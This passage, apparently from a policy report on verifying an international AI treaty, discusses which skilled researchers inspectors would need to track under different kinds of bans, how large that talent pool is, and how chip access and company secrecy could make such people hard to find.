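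The skill that matters depends on what a treaty forbids. Someone could break a limit on the size of training runs by scaling up a known recipe, so inspectors would have to consider everyone able to do that. Under a ban on research into better algorithms, inspectors would focus more on the people with the highest salaries. A general halt would stop the official frontier from moving, which would give a secret project time to catch up using ordinary skill.

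Baviskar and colleagues count people with relevant training and get a larger pool than Roytburg's. They have so far found about 9,700 former students of leading scientists in machine learning and language processing. Many of these people have never trained a large model, and the list omits many who have. The largest technology companies have not hired a disproportionate share of elite AI graduates, so watching only those companies would miss many of these graduates.

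A shortage of chips may partly explain the shortage of experienced people. PYMNTS's *Top AI Researchers Field Hundred-Million-Dollar Offers Amid Talent War* relays a New York Times report that the talent pool is small because few companies have enough computing power to train the most advanced systems. If so, a new company with enough chips could develop its own experts as well as hire them.

Safe Superintelligence, a startup co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, seems to be developing its own talent. Jin and Hagey report that most of its staff are not well known in Silicon Valley and that Sutskever looks for promising people he can mentor. The company also discourages staff from mentioning it on their LinkedIn profiles, partly so that rivals won't find them. An inspector who relied on public profiles would also have trouble finding them.
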